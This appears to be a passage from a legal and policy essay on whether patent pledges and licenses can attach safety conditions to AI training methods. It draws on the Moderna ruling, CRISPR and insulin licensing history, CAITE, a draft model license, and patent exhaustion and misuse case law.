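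An American court might rule differently, since American courts are more familiar with estoppel and Contreras has urged other judges to disregard the boilerplate. But the American lawsuit was on hold in July 2024 while the patent office reviewed two of Moderna's patents, and Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna’s mRNA Patents Unpatentable* (2025) reports that the office's appeal board rejected every claim it had been asked to review. If that result stands, Moderna will have fewer patent claims to enforce, so the pledge will matter less as a defense.

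### What the ruling means for OpenAI and Tesla

On Richards's reasoning, MBHB was wrong to say that OpenAI's pledge would give an accused infringer no defense, at least in Britain. A British company that used one of OpenAI's patented methods could say that OpenAI had consented, as long as none of the pledge's exceptions applied. MBHB would still be right that OpenAI can rescind the pledge. OpenAI doesn't call it irrevocable or say how long it will last, so OpenAI could end it by posting another web page, perhaps with immediate effect.

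Companies that use Tesla's patents are in a stronger position than Pfizer was, though it is not clear by how much. Richards would have rejected the idea that consent is irrevocable without a contract, but Tesla, unlike Moderna, used the word "irrevocable". A carmaker that began using a Tesla patent after reading the pledge could make a good argument from contract or estoppel. One that was already using the same technology in 2014 would have the same problem as Pfizer.

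The Moderna case is mildly encouraging for one part of the safety proposal, because it suggests that a patent owner can define the people it won't sue by something other than whether they file lawsuits. Moderna limited its pledge by what people did with the invention, first to vaccines against the pandemic and later to vaccines for certain countries. The judge treated the first limit as an ordinary description of who had permission. Nobody challenged that limit, so the case doesn't settle whether every condition on conduct is lawful.

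### Firm promises and the power to withdraw them

Developers will hesitate to build their work around a patented method if the owner can withdraw its pledge at any time. A pledge that can't be withdrawn would probably reassure them, but it would leave the owner with no control over those who turn out to be reckless.

This problem is more serious for users who have to invest more. A vaccine manufacturer builds factories and signs supply contracts years ahead, but an AI developer can often adopt a training method by changing some software. In the earlier example, a patented method saved 10% on a $50 million training run. If adopting the method costs $1 million, the developer is $4 million ahead after one run, even if the owner withdraws permission before the next. The developer might therefore be willing to use the method under a pledge that could end next year.

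A developer would be much less willing to start a training run that relies on the pledge if the pledge could end at any time. If the owner withdrew permission when the run was 60% complete, the developer would have to abandon $30 million of work or infringe the patent by finishing it. Under the Moderna ruling, the owner wouldn't have to give any notice.

The owner faces the opposite problem once training is over. Pfizer and BioNTech kept the benefit of Moderna's consent for everything they did before March 7, 2022. Likewise, if a laboratory trained a model with the owner's consent, withdrawing that consent later would not make the training an infringement. If the laboratory then behaved recklessly with the finished model, the owner could refuse permission for the next one but would have no patent claim over the training of this one. Tesla's standstill would avoid this result, because Tesla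 reserves the right to claim damages for past use from anyone who breaks its conditions.

### An irrevocable pledge with exact conditions

A pledge designed like Tesla's could reduce the conflict. The van maker can lose its protection only because of something it or its affiliates do, not because Tesla changes its mind. An AI developer could copy this design and replace the conditions about lawsuits with one about safety. It might irrevocably promise not to enforce its patent on a training method against anyone who runs a named test on each model they train with the method and publishes the results before releasing the model.

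A laboratory that ran the tests could then invest with some confidence. Its permission would survive a change of management at the owner, a quarrel with the owner, or the sale of the patent to a competitor (if the owner also copied Tesla's terms for buyers). A laboratory that skipped the tests would lose its protection and could owe damages for training it had already done. In this simple case firmness does not conflict with leverage, because the owner can give up the power to act against laboratories that run the tests and still keep it against those that don't.

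The condition has to be exact for this to work. Moderna's promise depended on a pandemic whose end nobody could date. OpenAI's depends on a harm that nobody has defined, so a laboratory can't check whether OpenAI will consider itself harmed. If the condition were to publish the results of a named test, the laboratory could check whether it had met it.

But exact conditions can go out of date. A condition about lawsuits will still make sense in 2046, while a test written for today's models could be useless within a year or two, and the owner could not replace it without breaking its promise. The owner could instead refer to a standard that an outside body keeps up to date. Some of the uncertainty would return, because users would have to trust that body to keep the standard reasonable, but the owner would not be the one changing it.

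An exact condition also permits some dangerous conduct. A laboratory could run the biological weapons test, publish the results, and still release a model that was very good at hacking into power stations. OpenAI's vague exception might cover this if the release harmed OpenAI's users, but an owner who had made an irrevocable pledge tied to one test could not enforce the patent. Nor could the owner enforce it if researchers discovered that the method itself made models harder to control. Moderna changed its pledge because circumstances had changed, and an owner worried about safety could have far better reasons to do so.

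In some countries, the owner may be able to withdraw a pledge even if it says "irrevocable". In Britain, a user with neither a contract nor evidence of reliance might have only consent, which the owner could withdraw. The owner could fix this by asking users to register on a web page and agree to run the tests, which would make a contract much easier to prove. Richards suggested something similar when he said that a manufacturer who needed certainty could ask Moderna for a contract. The pledge would then be closer to a standard license that anyone can sign. Large companies would probably register, but a student trying out the method over a weekend might not, and someone with bad intentions wouldn't.

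A compromise would be to make the promise irrevocable for each training run but not for the method as a whole. A laboratory that started a run in March could finish it and release the model under the March terms, even if the owner changed them in April. The new terms would apply only to later runs, ideally after several months' notice. This would protect the $30 million already spent on a half-finished run and still let the owner respond to new dangers. The laboratory's next run might face stricter terms, but that risk is easier to accept when the alternative is an older method that costs 10% more.

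## Patent licenses that have carried safety or ethical conditions

The conditions in OIN's license and Tesla's pledge mainly protect patent owners from lawsuits. A few owners, mostly universities and research institutes, have used patents to control how safely or ethically others use an invention. The strictest arrangements date from the 1920s, when two universities tested the products their licensees sold.

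### The Broad Institute's bans on some uses of CRISPR

CRISPR is a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. The Broad Institute, a joint effort by Harvard and MIT, owns some of the basic patents on it. Since 2014 it has signed more than 200 non-exclusive licenses, according to its *Licensing gene editing systems*. It refuses to license the technology for human germline editing, which alters eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. The institute's *Institutional policies on IP licensing* already included this rule for biomedical licenses in September 2016.

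That month the institute also began licensing CRISPR for agriculture. Its chief business officer, Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, listed three more bans:

- gene drives, which spread a new gene rapidly through a wild species and could disrupt ecosystems
- sterile "terminator" seeds, which would force farmers to buy seed every year (plants that are naturally sterile are exempt)
- modified tobacco, except in basic research or to manufacture something else, such as a medicine

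The seed company Monsanto accepted these terms. *The rise of the ethical license* (2017), by Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, describes a less publicized license granted two years before Monsanto's. It gave Editas Medicine exclusive rights to develop human treatments. Editas agreed not to edit human embryos or germ cells for any purpose, and not to modify animal cells to produce organs for human transplants.

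These conditions are far more precise than OpenAI's exception for "harm". A lawyer at Monsanto can find out whether a project involves a gene drive by asking the scientists. But like most RAIL clauses, the conditions only forbid uses. They do not require a licensee to test anything or report what it is doing.

Universities, other nonprofits and government agencies don't need a written license for internal research. They can accept company sponsorship as long as the research doesn't include making products for sale or performing commercial services for a fee. This reduces paperwork, but many of the scientists most likely to try something new therefore never sign a document containing the bans.

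### Whether the bans stopped anything

Projects that the Broad's bans prevented are hard to find. Rozen noted that nobody had ever sold terminator seeds, although the idea was more than 30 years old, and that federal agencies already oversaw many of the issues. The tobacco ban seems more likely to have cost a company some business. If a licensee dropped a project because of its license, the public would probably never hear of it, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence against the bans. But the Broad's published policies don't mention inspections, regular reports or action against any licensee.

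The germline ban did not prevent the births it was most obviously meant to prevent. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, China, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR to resist HIV. Almost two years earlier, Guerrini and colleagues had reported that Chinese researchers were trying a similar edit in embryos that could not develop.

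The Broad could argue that its refusal to license germline editing applies to academics too, whether or not they sign anything. But it would have needed a Chinese patent to sue over work done in China, and by November 2018 the twins had already been born. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and a patent would hardly have deterred someone willing to risk that.

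A company such as Editas has much more reason to obey. It disclosed its restrictions to investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and it could lose the license its business was built on. He Jiankui's experiment is therefore good evidence that a license can't stop a determined individual, but little evidence of whether the bans restrain companies.

### Esvelt's plan to open up gene-drive research

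Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, wanted to use patents to restrict the people the Broad exempts. In 2014, he had worked out how to build a gene drive with CRISPR. A few months later, a California laboratory independently had the same idea and used it to turn fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safety controls. If one fly had escaped, the change might have spread through the wild population.

In MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016), Esvelt proposed requiring university scientists to disclose their plans before starting gene-drive experiments and to follow safety procedures that he and other researchers had agreed on in 2015. Anyone who refused would face a patent claim. He compared the idea to copyleft, which also inspired CAITE, a later proposal for licensing AI.

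A patent suits this purpose because it would have bound the California laboratory even though the laboratory had copied nothing from Esvelt. He was a coauthor of a Harvard patent application on gene drives and was also talking to lawyers at Harvard and MIT about using their CRISPR patents. But American patent owners traditionally do not enforce their patents against basic researchers. Jacob Sherkow, a law professor, told the magazine that Esvelt's conditions would be lawful but that he "might have to sue people" to make them comply.

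The plan seems never to have been carried out. *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* (Scheinerman and Sherkow, 2021) still described it as a proposal. In slides for the European Parliament, Esvelt (2020) said that patents prevented companies from using gene drives for profit, but he also called for a registry where researchers would share proposals before starting experiments. He would have had less need for a registry if patents had already required researchers to share their proposals.

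A patent owner can keep companies out much more easily than it can make academics disclose their plans. It can refuse to license companies, and few will invest in a product they can't legally sell. To enforce disclosure, the owner has to find out who is doing the research and be prepared to sue a university over an experiment that earns no money. An AI developer that wanted every user of a training method to publish safety tests would face the harder task.

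### The case for ethical licenses

Guerrini and colleagues think that patent owners should restrict harmful uses much more often. They argue that the Broad could act quickly because it needed no one else's agreement, whereas governments and professional bodies have to bring many groups together. A patent owner that developed the technology may also be the first to see how people could misuse it. A license can address a specific danger more precisely than a law can and, unlike most professional guidelines, is enforceable in court. The restrictions last only until the patent expires, and in the meantime lawmakers can decide on permanent rules.

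They also expect licensees to be more willing to follow terms they helped negotiate. This is plausible for Monsanto, but a public AI pledge would set the same terms for thousands of people who had no part in writing them.

Guerrini and colleagues concede that restrictions make a license less valuable, so an institution that depends on the income may not want to "play ethicist". A rival patent owner may also be less scrupulous. The University of California was disputing the Broad's CRISPR patents, and other researchers were patenting their own uses of the technology. If one of them licensed germline editing, the Broad's refusal might not prevent it, and the fee would go to someone else. Older gene-editing tools also existed, and the CRISPR patents did not cover them.

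Scheinerman and Sherkow object that the public has no say in what a private patent owner forbids, and warn that an owner could quickly reverse its restrictions. They quote the scholar Shobita Parthasarathy's view that private licensing seems "ill-equipped to address complex societal and value-based concerns". They suggest that owners consult panels of ordinary citizens, or even give them some authority over licenses.

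The Broad consulted outside experts and published its reasons, which partly answers this objection. Guerrini and colleagues want all patent owners to publish their restrictions, and regard licenses as an addition to public regulation. That makes their position easier to defend for germline editing, which many scientists already opposed in 2017, than for a question that divides the public evenly.

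### Insulin and the university that tested every company's product

In January 1922, researchers at the University of Toronto gave an extract of animal pancreas to Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old close to death from diabetes, and he recovered. The extract, insulin, was dangerous if the manufacturer got its strength wrong, and no country then had an effective drug regulator. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) describes how the university applied for patents in 25 countries and used them to regulate insulin manufacturers.

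A company that wanted a license from the University of Toronto to make insulin had to describe its factory, its scientists and its supply of pancreases. The university could inspect the factory, and the scientific staff needed its approval. It turned several companies down. In 1923 it twice refused a Detroit firm that sold a different pancreatic extract, because patients might confuse that extract with insulin.

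Licensees also had to let the university's laboratory test their batches. They needed the university's approval for their advertising, and three auditors would settle any disagreement between them and the university about prices. In Britain, where the university had given its patent to the government's Medical Research Council, no company could sell a batch until the council's institute had tested and certified it.

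The University of Toronto charged a royalty of 5% of sales, which paid for testing North American companies' insulin free of charge. The university's history of the project quotes a May 1922 letter in which the discoverers and their colleagues proposed that the money go first to testing manufacturers' samples. The British council refused to take royalties because patients would end up paying them, so British companies paid for each test instead.

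Companies accepted the University of Toronto's conditions because they could not easily avoid the patent. It defined insulin partly by its effect on diabetics, so anyone who extracted it in a new way would still infringe. The university still nearly lost control when its first licensee, the American company Eli Lilly, discovered a better purification method and applied for a patent that could have overshadowed Toronto's. The university persuaded Lilly to hand it over, then required all licensees to put their improvements into a shared patent pool. An AI developer would need a similar rule, since people improve training methods every few months.

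Public respect and unpublished knowledge made the patents more effective. The British council doubted that Toronto's patent would survive a legal challenge, but thought companies would be reluctant to challenge a respected public body over a lifesaving drug. The council also had practical knowledge that the patent left out, and believed that "nobody in England can make or test Insulin satisfactorily" without it. A developer who publishes a method in full can't rely on withheld knowledge in this way.

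Some evidence suggests that the patents improved safety. Insulin could not be patented in Denmark, and the British scientist Henry Dale reported that a profit-minded Danish firm had hindered the local committee's efforts to control quality. Dale had worked on the council's program, so he was not a neutral witness, and one firm in one country is weak evidence. But Cassier and Sinding describe a second example from the same period, in which the owner of patents on scarlet fever serums sued companies for refusing quality control.

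In 1941 the United States began requiring the Food and Drug Administration to test and certify every batch of insulin. The following year Lilly stopped sending its samples to Toronto, pointing out that the basic patents had expired. The licenses had filled a gap in the law for almost two decades, and Guerrini and colleagues hope ethical licenses will also fill gaps in the law.

### Vitamin D, quack cures and margarine

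Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, discovered in the early 1920s that ultraviolet light could add vitamin D to food, which could then prevent rickets, a disease that deforms children's bones. He worried about fraud, and soon after his announcement a Chicago drugstore was selling "Bottled Sunshine", supposedly olive oil treated with ultraviolet light, for $1.25 a bottle.

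*Patenting University Research* (Apple, 1989) recounts how Steenbock assigned his patents to the new Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation. The foundation licensed only five drug companies, partly because a small number was easier to supervise. Its laboratory bought the companies' products in ordinary drugstores and measured the vitamin D in them, and its staff reviewed and rewrote licensees' advertisements.

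Steenbock's colleague Stephen Babcock had given away his invention for measuring the fat in milk instead of patenting it, and Steenbock had seen some manufacturers sell cheap, inaccurate copies. Farmers lost trust in the test until state laboratories began checking the equipment. F. B. Morrison, a Wisconsin professor who generally opposed patenting, saw the same case as an argument against patents, because people still cited Babcock's test whenever they wanted to show how much money university research could save the public.

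Steenbock's control weakened as companies found other sources of vitamin D. The drug company Upjohn made a concentrate from unusually potent Icelandic cod-liver oil, and many dairies preferred a cheaper additive called Vitex. In 1936 a trade magazine praised vitamin D beer, the sort of product Steenbock used to ridicule. He advised the foundation not to protest, because it could no longer protect the public now that brewers had other ways to get the vitamin. This is probably the clearest historical evidence for premise 2, that conditions work only on people who need the method.

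The foundation also used its patents to protect Wisconsin's dairy industry. It refused to license margarine makers because margarine competed with butter. Poor families ate margarine, and their children were especially likely to have rickets.

The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation's refusal to license margarine makers came up when the foundation sued a California company for infringement. In November 1944 the Ninth Circuit held the patents invalid, in an opinion published as *Vitamin Technologists v. Wisconsin Alumni Research F.* (1945). The judges also criticized the foundation's treatment of margarine, which they called "the butter of the poor". When the foundation asked for a rehearing, it explained that people at the university had feared margarine makers would exaggerate the benefits of their product. The judges were unconvinced, since the foundation already supervised other licensees'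 advertising. They held that the refusal was against the public interest and was reason enough to deny the foundation an injunction, even if the patents had been valid.

Time's *Storm Over Sunshine D* reported the Justice Department's allegation that the foundation had conspired with 16 companies to suppress competition.

The California company had also objected to the foundation's control over the strength of licensees' products, but the court did not base its decision on that. The judges were angry that the foundation refused to let one industry use the invention at all, for reasons that seemed to have more to do with protecting butter producers than children. An AI company that refused to license a competitor and called it a safety measure could face similar suspicion. It would be in a better position if it licensed anyone who passed a published test, including competitors.

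### Bluetooth's qualification tests

The patent license for Bluetooth, the wireless standard that connects phones to headphones, is a modern example of one that depends on passing tests. An older textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Qualification and Type Approval*, explains that the companies behind the standard license key patents free of charge to manufacturers whose products pass. The Bluetooth SIG, which runs the standard, adds in *Do I need to be a member* that only its members benefit from the patent license.

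The Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Patent/Copyright License Agreement* (2016) defines the "compliant portion" of a product as the part that follows the Bluetooth specification, has been through the qualification process and meets the organization's current requirements. The organization can change those requirements, so the tests can keep up with the technology. An irrevocable pledge tied to a single AI test would lack that flexibility.

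Bluetooth's most visible enforcement relies on its trademark, however. The Bluetooth SIG's *Protecting all members by ensuring Bluetooth enabled products are properly qualified* describes monthly checks of products on the market and a public database of those that have qualified. Customs officers consult the database and may seize a product that isn't in it. They don't need to work out whether the product infringes a patent, because the box has the word "Bluetooth" on it. An AI developer could similarly let companies that pass its tests use a certification mark, which a hospital could look up before buying a model.

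Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to meet the specification, since customers return headphones that won't connect to their phones. Customers are much less likely to notice if a company hasn't tested whether its chatbot would help with biological weapons.

### How an AI training method compares

The table compares a typical AI training method, such as a patented alternative to GRPO that its owner licenses for free, with the four licensing systems that went into operation.

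| | CRISPR | Insulin | Vitamin D | Bluetooth | AI training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do users need the patent? | Often, but there are rival owners and older tools | Yes, it covered almost any preparation | At first, but much less by the late 1930s | Yes, to make a compatible product | Weak: similar methods usually exist |
| How many users are there? | Over 200 licensees, plus unlicensed academics | A few drug companies | Five drug companies and a limited group of food makers | Many, but they have to join | Mixed: few large developers, countless small users |
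| Can outsiders see the product? | Some products, but not most experiments | Yes, and they can test it | Yes, and they can test it | Yes, with its name on the box | Weak: they may see the model, but not how the developer trained it |
| Is there a funded office to check compliance? | A licensing office, but no published inspection program | Yes, paid for by royalties | Yes, paid for by royalties | Yes, with monthly checks | Weak: a free license brings in no money |
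| Can someone measure compliance? | The bans are clear, but there is no routine test | Yes, by the strength of a batch | Yes, by the vitamin D content | Yes, by the qualification tests | Mixed: it is easy to check for a report, but hard to judge the testing |

With a patented AI training method, the biggest difficulty is detecting whether a developer has used it. The University of Toronto's insulin patent covered the drug as well as the process, so the university could test a vial without knowing much about how the company had made it. The owner of a training method may be able to test a finished model, but would need separate evidence that the developer used the patented method, because a dangerous result doesn't prove it.

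Funding is an easier problem to solve. In the earlier example, a patented method saved a company $5 million on a $50 million training run. If the patent owner charged 5% of the saving, it would collect $250,000, and twenty such runs a year would bring in $5 million for a testing laboratory. Small users could still use the method for free. This would concentrate the checking on the few developers that train the largest models, much as the Wisconsin foundation kept its list of drug companies short enough to supervise.

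## Writing a safety condition into an AI patent license

The University of Toronto could choose its insulin licensees and inspect their factories. A developer who publishes a training method must instead write license terms for people it doesn't know, who will pass the method and the models they make with it to others. Premise 3 of the argument is that these terms can lawfully depend on safety conduct and still apply to those later users.

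### CAITE and the "troll for good"

The fullest published proposal is Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), which Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner described in *Science* in 2023. Schmit and Wagner explained it to general readers the same year in an Undark article, *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*.

Under CAITE, a developer would give away a model or training dataset with a share-alike license. Anyone who built on it would have to follow ethical rules and pass them on. Schmit and Wagner suggest requiring companies to assess and disclose the risks of their AI products, label deepfakes, and report any bias they discover.

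Each developer would also hand a single "quasi-governmental" body the power to enforce its license. This body would decide who had broken the rules, and it could fine offenders, recall harmful models, reward whistleblowers and update its guidance as AI changed. Schmit and Wagner compare it to a patent troll, a company that buys intellectual property in order to sue people, but call this one a "troll for good" that would answer to the community of AI developers. They leave open who would run it and where.

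They expect the system to grow because companies that didn't join would miss out on a large supply of shared models and data. They also think a private body could revise its rules faster than a legislature, and that government regulators could take CAITE compliance into account.

CAITE relies on rights in models and data rather than on patents, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers models. Patents would give the enforcement body a firmer right, but only if it received more than the power to sue. In *Morrow v. Microsoft* (2007), one trust had received a bankrupt company's patent and a second had received the right to sue over it. The Federal Circuit held that the second trust could not bring the case. In 2013, the Ninth Circuit ruled similarly on copyright against Righthaven, a company that sued people for reposting newspaper articles while the newspaper kept control of the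 rights.

Developers would therefore have to transfer ownership of their patents to the CAITE body, or join its lawsuits. A company might well hesitate to give its best patent to an organization that its competitors help run.

The power to fine people is even harder to create by license. A private body can ask a court for damages, or agree on a sum in advance with people who accept its terms. But American courts won't enforce an agreed sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss, and a developer who gives a method away loses little money when someone skips a safety test. CAITE would probably need legislation before it could impose fines large enough to deter a big company. If it relied on settlements for income in the meantime, it would have an incentive to pursue startups that can't afford to defend themselves in court.

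### A license that spreads itself

*A Viral License for AI Safety*, an earlier Effective Altruism Forum post by Vendrov and Kozak, drew on the General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code has to release the whole program on the same terms, however many times the code has changed hands. Vendrov and Kozak wanted to spread a property such as "audited by an AI safety org" in the same way.

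Some of the proposed clauses are much more demanding than others. A developer might have to show a model to an outside safety researcher before releasing it, or describe it publicly a week in advance so that people could raise concerns. A very successful company might have to give away part of its earnings. Under a "join the winner" clause, a company would stop competing with a careful project that was close to building human-level AI and start helping it. A committee of respected people would decide who had broken the license, perhaps with an automated test so that it didn't have to judge every case.

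A reader objected that large companies avoid GPL software and write their own versions, and could not imagine a program good enough for Google to accept such terms. Vendrov replied that the GPL threatens a company's whole business by forcing it to share its code, while most of the proposed clauses would add only a small burden. He conceded that a clause binding users to future versions of the license, written by someone else, might frighten companies as much as the GPL does.

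A patent partly resolves the reader's objection, because Google couldn't avoid the patent by writing a new program and would have to find a different method. But another reader worried that it would be very hard to turn broad principles into rules clear enough for a lawyer to tell whether an employer was obeying them, and a patent doesn't solve that problem.

Newer proposals still rely on copyright. *The case for contextual copyleft* (2026) describes a license whose obligations would pass from open-source code to any generative model trained on it.

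### A short model license

The draft below is for an imaginary patent on a training method, called the Method. A real license would need definitions and a list of tests.

> 1. Anyone may use the Method free of charge, but only for a qualifying training run.
> 2. A run qualifies only if the user (a) does not train the model to break into computers without permission or to help make biological or chemical weapons, and (b) carries out the tests on the list in force when the run starts, and publishes the results before anyone outside the user's organization gets access to the model.
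> 3. The user promises to report any serious incident involving the model within 15 days of learning of it.
> 4. The user promises to attach this license to every copy of the model and of any code that carries out the Method, and to supply copies only to people who accept the license.
> 5. If the user breaks clause 3 or 4 and does not fix the breach within 60 days of a warning, clause 1 no longer covers the user's later runs.
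> 6. These terms end when the patent expires. They never apply to a model trained without the Method.

Clause 2 is a license condition, while clauses 3 and 4 are contractual promises. Clause 2 makes permission for a training run depend on what the user does afterwards. Most open licenses end when the user breaks them, which would be almost useless here because release comes weeks after training. If a company trained with permission and then released an untested model, ending its permission on the release date would leave the training lawful, and releasing weights is not a use of a training method.

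A court might not accept this. In the computer game case *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit preferred to read unclear terms as promises, because taking away someone's permission is harsh. The draft tries to be clear, but no reported American decision seems to deal with a patent license whose scope depends on a safety test run after the invention has been used. As a fallback, an owner could add a promise not to sue, as Tesla did, and keep the right to claim damages for past use from anyone who skipped the tests.

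The draft also omits some terms a cautious owner might want. The user has to publish the test results but doesn't have to pass the tests, so a company could release a model that did badly. It could also use an untested model internally for as long as it liked. Stricter terms are possible, but "publish the results" is much easier to check than "release only safe models".

Clause 2(a) describes what the user trains the model to do and does not refer to the user's motives. Discussing a different clause, Dolan, of the Linux Foundation, rejected an exception for lawsuits brought in good faith. He wrote that every plaintiff would claim to qualify and that "a license term cannot adjudicate motive."

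### Ruth releases her weights

Ruth runs a small company that uses the Method to train a programming assistant. She carries out the tests, publishes the results and posts the weights online with the license attached.

The owner's right to limit her permission has a long history. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), the owner of patents on amplifiers had licensed a manufacturer to make them only for home and amateur use. The manufacturer knowingly sold some for use in cinemas to a company that also knew about the limit. The US Supreme Court held that both had infringed. Lawyers call this kind of restriction a field-of-use limit. The case directly supports clause 2(a), which withholds permission for certain purposes. A testing requirement isn't quite a field of use, but the same reasoning should apply, because an owner who could refuse Ruth permission altogether can generally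 give her permission for tested models only.

If Ruth had skipped the tests, her training run would have infringed the patent, but forgetting to attach the license would only have broken a promise. In that case, the owner could warn her, and she could fix the mistake by adding a file. If every clause were a condition, one missing file could turn a $50 million training run into an infringement, and companies would avoid the Method. Older software licenses also give people time to correct mistakes. Under the Mozilla Public License 1.1, as Dolan describes it, a user who sues over patents gets 60 days' notice and a chance to remedy the problem before losing any rights.

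Clause 4 appears to extend the license from Ruth to everyone who gets the model from her. In American law, a rule called patent exhaustion limits how far the license can extend. Once a patent owner sells an item, or someone else sells it with the owner's permission, the owner's patent rights over that item end.

The leading case is *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Another company bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. The Supreme Court held that Lexmark had given up its patent rights in the cartridges by selling them, even though its customers had agreed to the restrictions. The Court added that the same is true when a licensee makes an authorized sale and gets its customers to sign a restriction. The licensee can sue a customer who breaks the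 restriction for breach of contract, but not for patent infringement.

The Court made no exception for safety. In *Mallinckrodt v. Medipart* (1992), the Federal Circuit had allowed a manufacturer to use its patent to enforce a "single use only" label on a device that delivered radioactive mist to patients' lungs. Hospitals had been sending used devices to another company to clean and repack. In *Lexmark*, the Court rejected that approach for items the patent owner has sold. Ruth's charging nothing makes no difference, because the Federal Circuit applied exhaustion to blood glucose meters that a manufacturer had given away in *LifeScan v. Shasta* (2013).

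The patent owner can refuse Ruth permission if she doesn't test, and can make her promise to pass the terms on. But if she complies, the people who download her model are bound by contract at most, unless they also use the patented method.

### Tom fine-tunes the weights to attack hospitals

Tom downloads Ruth's model from a website that copied the weights but left out the license. He then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, to break into hospital computers. Clause 2(a) forbids using the Method for this purpose, but Tom infringes only if he uses the Method.

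| What Tom does | Does he infringe the patent on the Method? |
|---|---|
| Runs Ruth's model without changing it | No, because he doesn't train anything |
| Fine-tunes it with some other method | No |
| Fine-tunes it with the Method, using code he wrote himself | Almost certainly |
| Fine-tunes it with the Method, using training code that Ruth released | Unsettled |

If Tom uses a different method, he doesn't infringe the patent, and he hasn't broken a contract, because he never accepted the license. Prosecutors would have to handle any hospital break-in without patent law. This is a serious gap, because there are many ways to fine-tune a model.

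If he writes his own code for the Method, he might claim that Ruth's authorized release of the weights exhausted the patent. He could cite *Quanta v. LG Electronics* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that selling an item can exhaust a patent on a method. LG had licensed Intel to sell chips, and a computer maker combined them with standard parts from other companies to carry out LG's patented methods. The Court found that the chips contained everything inventive about those methods and had no reasonable use except to carry them out. Ruth's finished weights don't meet this test because they are the product of the Method, don't carry it out, and can be used for many other things.

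But if she released training code whose only real use is to run the Method, that code looks a lot like Intel's chips, and an ordinary computer looks like the standard parts. Tom could then argue that her authorized release freed him to run the code for any purpose, even a banned one.

The owner could answer that Ruth never transferred ownership. She licensed copies of a program, and under *Lexmark* an owner may restrict its licensees. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument about copyright in boxed software in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010). The owner could also rely on *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), in which a farmer bought patented soybeans and planted them to grow more. The Supreme Court held that exhaustion let him eat or resell the beans but not make new ones, and every download also makes a new copy. The Supreme Court has never decided whether downloaded software or weights count as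 an item that someone has sold, so a careful lawyer could not promise either the owner or Tom a win.

These arguments would matter far more if the owner had also patented the network's design. Even running the model would then use a patented invention, so Tom would need permission for everything he did with the model. He would argue that Ruth's release had exhausted that patent too, and the owner would argue that Tom's fine-tuned model was a new copy that nobody had authorized.

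The hospitals have no patent claim against Tom, because only the owner, or someone with substantial rights in the patent, can sue for infringement. But a license can give victims a contractual right to sue. Corporate Accountability Lab, a human rights group, did this in its Hippocratic License 3.0, a copyright license for software. Users accept a legal duty toward people whose human rights they might violate, and victims can sue users who breach it. The group argues that Google should have put its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons into its licenses, because Google could easily abandon a promise that nobody could enforce.

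Adding that right to clause 4 would help if Tom had accepted the license, but he would probably avoid accepting it. The Hippocratic License also contains an optional ban on users that conduct military activities, whatever they use the software for. A patent owner who copied this ban would refuse permission based on who the user is. That is easier to check than the user's purpose, but the ban would also exclude an army hospital that wanted to read X-rays.

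### Ines never took the license

Ines works for a competitor of Ruth's and has never seen the license. She reads the paper about the Method, writes her own program, trains a model and releases it without any tests.

This is the easiest case for the owner. Ines used the Method outside the permission in clause 1, so she infringed. She can't argue exhaustion, because she didn't get anything from the owner or a licensee. She also can't plead ignorance, because a patent binds people who have never heard of it.

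But Ines hasn't promised anything, so the owner can sue her only for using the Method, not for failing to report an incident or pass on the terms. If the owner wants tests and reports, it has to offer a settlement in which she agrees to them in return for forgiveness. This is a reasonable request. Vendrov and Kozak note that courts around the world have forced large companies to comply with the GPL as well as pay damages.

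Suppose instead that Ines had tested her model and published the results because her company always does. Clause 1 applies to "anyone", so she could probably claim permission after the fact. The owner's only reason to complain would be that Ines still wouldn't be bound to report incidents. Requiring users to register first would fix that, but it would also make infringers of people who tested and published without ever hearing of the license.

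### Terms that could cost the owner its patent

Ines can also raise the defense of patent misuse, which depends on the terms of a license she never signed. Under this rule, an owner who uses a patent to control something beyond the invention can't enforce the patent until the misuse stops and its effects have worn off.

In *Morton Salt v. Suppiger* (1942), a company leased canners its patented machines for adding salt tablets to canned food, on the condition that they buy its tablets. The company sued a rival that made similar machines. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the patent, even though the rival had never been subject to the condition. One improper license condition can therefore prevent a patent owner from enforcing the patent against anyone.

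Later law favors patent owners more. Congress changed the statute in 1988 so that tying a patent license to another purchase is misuse only if the owner has market power. It also provided that refusing to license a patent isn't misuse. In *Princo v. ITC* (2010), the Federal Circuit kept the doctrine narrow, holding that an owner commits misuse only by using the patent itself to restrain competition beyond the rights it grants. A license term requiring people to test the models they train with the Method looks safe under these rules.

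Some stronger versions of the rule would be riskier. An owner might want every licensee to test all its models, including those trained without the patented method. In *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1969), the Supreme Court held that it is misuse to insist on royalties for products that don't use the patent, and a court could treat a duty to test such products in the same way. An owner might also want the duty to last forever, but in *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the Court confirmed that royalties for using a patent can't continue after it expires. Clause 6 of the draft avoids both problems, but it also ends the safety condition on a fixed date.

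An owner that required licensees to buy tests from its own laboratory would come close to the facts of *Morton Salt*. It would do better to let any qualified laboratory run the tests. If the owner also sells models, its control over the list of tests could cause trouble too, because it could add a test that favors its own models. An outside body could keep the list instead.

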